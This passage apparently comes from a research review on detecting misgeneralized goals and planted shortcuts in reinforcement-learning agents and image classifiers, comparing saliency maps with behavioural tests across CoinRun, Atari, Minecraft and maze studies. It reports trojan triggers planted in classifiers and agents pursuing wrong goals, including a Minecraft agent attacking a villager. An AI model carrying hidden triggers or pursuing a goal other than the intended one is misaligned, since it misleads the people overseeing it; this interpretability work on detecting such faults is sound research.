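A longer map would still only describe what happened, whereas a claim about a goal is partly about what would happen if things were different. Ward and colleagues make this explicit in their definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good, had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway.

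In a simplified form, an agent that follows policy $\pi$ intends an outcome $O$ if there is an alternative policy $\hat\pi$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U \text{ with } O \text{ fixed as it would be under } \pi\big],$$

where $U$ is whatever the agent is trying to maximise. The full definition also requires that fixing anything less would not be enough, which keeps side effects from counting as intended.

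A hypothetical agent reaches the coin on 99% of ordinary levels by running right. The table compares running right with standing still under each of two possible goals.

| What the agent values | Running right | Standing still | Standing still, coin guaranteed as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the coin | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Reaching the right-hand end | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

The two goals give the same result for everything the agent can do on an unaltered level. They differ only in the last column, where someone has intervened to guarantee the coin. An agent whose goal is the coin then no longer needs to run, which shows that it intended to get the coin, while the guarantee changes nothing for an agent with the other goal.

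Nobody can read $U$ off a trained network, so Ward and colleagues tested CoinRun agents with a version of the test that depends only on behaviour. They prove that it agrees with the version that uses $U$ if the agent always acts optimally after an intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. CoinRun agents don't meet these conditions, and Ward and colleagues accept that such systems may not be agents in their precise sense of the word.

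Their verdict that the standard CoinRun agent didn't intend to get the coin is also more cautious than it first seems. A full test would check every combination of outcomes that includes the coin, which is infeasible. Without that check, they claim only that the coin was not a sufficient reason *on its own* for running to the end. It could still have been one reason among several. The definition allows for such combined reasons, as when someone gives to charity partly to help and partly for the tax deduction, but might not give for either reason alone.

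The test also assumes that the agent and the observer understand the situation in the same way, which is a lot to assume of an agent with no memory. Suppose an experimenter awarded the coin at the start of a level and let play continue. An agent that sought coins could not detect the award, and with no coin in view it would run right as usual. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that it hadn't been seeking the coin. A fair test has to make the change visible in the agent's image, for example by putting the coin on a ledge behind the agent and recording whether it turns back.

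## Attempts to find shortcuts in other agents and models

The maps made on ordinary CoinRun levels did not reveal that the agent would run past a moved coin. Researchers have looked for similar mistakes in Atari agents, image classifiers, a Minecraft agent and maze agents. In some of these studies they had planted the misleading cue themselves, and in others nobody suspected it at first. This difference matters because someone who already suspects that the agent relies on the end wall can check whether a map highlights it, while someone who doesn't would probably take a bright patch on the wall as a sign that the agent knows where the level ends.

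### Hint pixels in Atari games

The most favourable result comes from an experiment by Greydanus and colleagues. For each of three Atari games, they encoded a strong agent's most probable action in a few pixels at the top of every frame, then trained new agents to copy the strong agent's choices. Some of the new agents could read the action from these pixels. For a control group, the pixels held random values, so those agents had to use the game itself.

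After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at least as well as people, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference between them in all three games.

The researchers then tested whether the maps helped non-experts. They showed 31 students at Oregon State University two agents playing Breakout, one of each kind, first without maps and then with them. Each time, the students chose the agent with the more robust strategy.

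| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students who chose correctly rose from 11 to 18. With the maps, 67.7% also named the hint pixels as the main thing the first agent used, the same share that had named the ball without the maps.

The maps clearly helped, although 13 of the 31 students still chose wrongly or couldn't tell. No group watched the plain videos twice, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. The cue was also easy to recognize as wrong, because the hint pixels play no part in Breakout and any saliency on them is suspicious. Walls, however, affect how a CoinRun agent should move.

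Greydanus and colleagues also used maps to examine agents that played badly without a planted shortcut. Their partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to track the corridors they had cleared of dots, and the ghosts were not salient. This led the researchers to look at the rewards, where they noticed that the agent received zero when a ghost caught it. The map was useful, and they could confirm the finding without it. But they already knew that something was wrong with these agents because the scores were poor, whereas CoinRun agents with the wrong goal score very well on ordinary levels.

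### Classifiers with a cue the user doesn't suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the person reading a saliency map doesn't know what to look for, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognize dog breeds. They added a hospital's text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images for one class.

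They first checked that the classifiers used the cue. A model counted as relying on it if adding the cue to images from other classes changed the prediction to the planted class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

The researchers then compared each model's maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag. They used structural similarity, which measures how alike two pictures look. By their rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. The table covers three of their four attribution methods.

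| Method | Model | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Plain gradient | Normal | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | Relies on the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Integrated gradients | Normal | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | Relies on the tag | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Normal model, same method | Normal | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

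The maps usually highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also did so when the model hardly used it. For dog breeds, integrated gradients gave almost the same score in both cases, and the plain gradient gave a higher score for the normal model. A bright patch on the tag is therefore poor evidence that the model depends on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

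A user who doesn't know about the tag may not have images that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared maps from the two kinds of model on untagged images and concluded that the maps gave no clear sign of the shortcut. Their results are more ambiguous. For bone age, the integrated gradients maps from the two kinds had a similarity of only 0.35. But separately trained models may well produce different maps anyway, and an investigator with only one model can't make this comparison.

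The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to say, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned only some of the participants about possible spurious cues.

Both groups gave the model that relied on a spurious cue a median rating of 4 when they saw no explanation of its predictions, and 3 when they saw maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Only the group that had received the warning and used TCAV rejected the model, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, but the user has to choose the concept and supply example images.

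Adebayo and colleagues stress that none of the uninformed groups clearly rejected the faulty model. However, those shown SmoothGrad maps rated the normal model 4 and the faulty one 3. The maps may have raised some doubts, but not enough for participants to identify the problem.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the more general conclusion. It proposes a way to score how well different kinds of explanation detect a spurious cue the user doesn't know about, and concludes that some kinds may be effective.

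### Sixteen attribution methods and an edge detector

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the maps on an easier task in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted trojans, faults that make a network give a chosen wrong answer when a certain trigger appears. For example, when a smiley emoji was pasted into a picture of almost anything, the network labelled the picture "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.

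The researchers planted 12 trojans and used the trojans triggered by a pasted patch to test 16 attribution methods on two image classifiers. The 100 test images already contained a trigger, so the methods only had to highlight its location. The researchers scored each attribution map by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with the patch's true position.

The baseline was a simple edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and does not use the classifier. Only occlusion, a perturbation method that covers one part of the image at a time, consistently beat it. Five other methods, including the plain gradient but not integrated gradients, did somewhat better than the baseline on average.

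The scoring is harsh on maps that mark only a few pixels. Suppose the patch covers a share $p$ of the image, and a map marks a share $k$ of the patch, equally strongly, and nothing else. Its correlation with the true position is

$$\sqrt{\frac{k(1-p)}{1-kp}}.$$

The patches were 64 pixels across in images 224 pixels across, so $p$ is about 0.08. A map that marked only a tenth of the patch, and nothing outside it, would score about 0.30. Occlusion is probably better suited to this measure because it covers whole blocks. The result is still bad for the other methods, because a person looking for an unknown fault would also have to notice those few pixels among everything else on the map.

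Casper and colleagues also tested nine methods that synthesize images to trigger the fault, so the user doesn't need an example of the trigger. They showed the resulting images to 1,000 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options. With even the best single methods, people chose correctly less than 50% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Synthesis could in principle reveal a problem that never appears in the training images, such as how an agent responds to a coin without a wall. But when Hilton and colleagues tried synthesis on the 2020 CoinRun agent, they got only clouds of colour.

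Casper and colleagues warn that trojans create unusually strong associations, so ordinary faults may be harder to find. They also say it is unclear how much failing their benchmark counts against a method.

### What carries over to game agents

These scores don't transfer directly to CoinRun because the researchers tested maps over pixels, not attribution to a hidden layer. There is also no known correct map for a goal, as there is for a classifier with a planted tag.

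The false alarms probably carry over to CoinRun in some form. Like the hospital tag, the coin is a distinctive object, so a saliency map might mark it even if the coin has little effect on what the agent does.

The blurred background covered much of the image and was hard to see in the saliency maps. An agent's tendency to run right would be even harder to see in them.

Researchers can change a game and watch what the agent does, which is a large advantage over studying X-ray classifiers. If they change enough things, they don't need to know the wrong cue in advance. The next three cases relied mostly on such experiments.

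### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered agents' reliance on the opponent's paddle in Pong by building an agent whose decisions a person can read. The researchers gave this agent a list of objects and their positions from the game's memory. The agent computes relations between the objects, such as distances, and a decision tree uses these to choose an action.

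When the researchers followed the tree, they found that it compared the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball. The height of the opponent's paddle has a correlation above 0.99 with the height of the ball, and the ball flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide.

The researchers then checked whether ordinary deep learning agents, which receive only the picture, had the same weakness. They made the opponent invisible while it continued to play, and the agents' scores fell to about the level of random play. The researchers got the idea for this experiment from the decision tree. The importance maps marked the ball as well as both paddles and had given no reason to suspect the weakness.

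An invisible opponent also makes the picture unfamiliar, which could explain some of the drop. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) tested PPO agents against a visible opponent that stands still after returning the ball. Pong scores range from −21 to 21.

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on ordinary Pong | 16.0 | −12.6 |
| Agent trained with the changed opponent | Not given | 18.1 |
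| People | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Random play | Not given | −20.1 |

The changed game isn't too difficult, since agents can learn it and people did about as well as before. All the usual objects are still on the screen, so this result is better evidence that the agents had relied on the opponent's movements. The agents still beat random play, so they may have used the ball a little.

Greydanus and colleagues had also suspected a Pong agent of relying on its particular opponent. As the ball approached, their map showed little saliency except on the agent's own paddle. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability with a memorized sequence of moves, and said that watching it play could not have revealed this. They didn't test the claim by changing the opponent. Their agent had a memory and was trained differently, so it may have used a different shortcut from the later agents.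 Their suspicion came from a map with almost no saliency on the opponent, while the later maps highlighted the opponent and did not lead to suspicion.

In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues present Pong and CoinRun as cases where importance maps are not enough to detect the wrong goal, so the game must be changed. The Pong experiments support this well. In CoinRun, the gradient maps did highlight the end wall, but the agent then ran straight through a permeable wall.

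### A villager under the leaves

The Minecraft agent VPT learned first from 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then through reinforcement learning. Its task is to make a diamond pickaxe, and it begins by finding a tree and chopping four logs. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) showed that the agent can attack a person-like character instead of a tree.

The researchers started from the observation that vision models often recognize objects by incidental features. They looked for places where villagers in brown clothes stood under leaves. The agent sometimes attacked these villagers, but they ran away. The researchers then replaced the trunk of an oak with a villager and put invisible barriers around the villager. In roughly 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches.

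The researchers used saliency maps only as an additional check, and both of their saliency methods passed the randomization tests described earlier. From a distance, the agent's saliency fell more on a tree's leaves than on its trunk. Someone who noticed this first might have guessed that leaves over something brown would attract the agent, though the researchers don't say the maps gave them the idea. When they showed the agent a real tree and a villager under leaves, the real tree was slightly more salient, so that map would hardly have led anyone to expect the agent to attack the villager.

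The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, but the agent may be making a simpler mistake, still trying to get wood but failing to recognize the villager. This resembles the CoinRun critic's response to a coin-like shape in the background. Attribution seems better suited to finding such errors than to finding a wrong goal. A CoinRun agent with a wrong goal might recognize a coin and still run past it.

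The same study shows why single episodes can mislead. The researchers once gave the agent enough logs to make a crafting table, and it picked them up, dropped them and went to look for trees. They ran more than 500 further episodes before it did this again. They also studied only one trained version of the agent and say others might behave differently.

### Yellow gems and red lines

Langosco and colleagues had also trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they later offered the agents a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agents generally went to the gem, apparently preferring colour to shape.

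Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this preference without saliency maps, by training more than 1,000 agents and testing them on over 10 million episodes. They first noticed that when the game shrank each image for the agent, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. Some of the original preference may therefore have come from the gem being easier to see.

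Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew both objects and used small mazes with no dead ends. Most agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many agents chose it and others chose the gem. The agents differed only in the random seed for their training, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels.

This seems to happen because the agent receives the image as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A yellow object appears in both the red and the green grid, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line using either one.

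| Grid the agent uses | Yellow gem | Red line | Green line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Visible | Visible | Not visible |
| Green | Visible | Not visible | Visible |

The table covers mazes with a black background, which the researchers used to test this explanation. In these mazes, an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for about 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line. The choice of grid therefore explains much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour.

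The researchers also corrected for objects that an agent reaches by accident. An agent heading for the line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference. The invisible-coin baseline in CoinRun is the same kind of correction.

A separate gradient map for each colour grid might have suggested the explanation sooner. A map that combines the grids would hide it, and the gradient maps Langosco and colleagues made for CoinRun averaged over the grids. Even a good map of one maze agent would be little help in understanding another, since changing the seed could change the agent's preference.

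### The results side by side

Planting a cue tests whether researchers can use saliency maps to confirm a shortcut they already suspect. The maps have been much less useful for finding cues that nobody suspects, which is a harder task.

None of the studies below applied attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and behavioural tests to the same agent with a misgeneralized goal, so they can't show which method would find the goal most reliably. One could compare them in CoinRun by training some agents with the coin always at the end of the level and others with the coin in random places. Separate teams, each using one method and only ordinary levels, would then try to tell the two kinds of agent apart.

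| Study | Cue known in advance? | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greydanus and colleagues, hint pixels | Yes, to the researchers | Perturbation maps shown to 31 students | Correct choices rose from 11 to 18 |
| Greydanus and colleagues, Ms. Pac-Man | No, but the agents played badly | Perturbation maps, then a check of the rewards | Found no penalty for being caught |
| Adebayo and colleagues, image comparisons | Tested both ways | Four attribution methods | Often marked a known tag, but with many false alarms; struggled with blur |
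| Adebayo and colleagues, user study | Only to some participants | SmoothGrad maps | Lower ratings for the faulty model, but no clear rejection |
| Casper and colleagues | Yes, with the trigger in the image | 16 attribution methods | Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector |
| Delfosse and colleagues, Pong | No | Decision tree, then an invisible opponent | Found reliance on the opponent; maps had looked sound |
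| Delfosse and colleagues, *HackAtari* | Yes, from the earlier Pong study | Opponent that stands still | Score fell from 16.0 to −12.6 |
| Jucys and colleagues | Suspected from work on vision models | Staged scenes, with maps as an extra check | Agent killed the villager in roughly 30% of episodes |
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Colour suspected, but not the separate grids | Behavioural tests without maps | Traced much of the preference to the colour grid |
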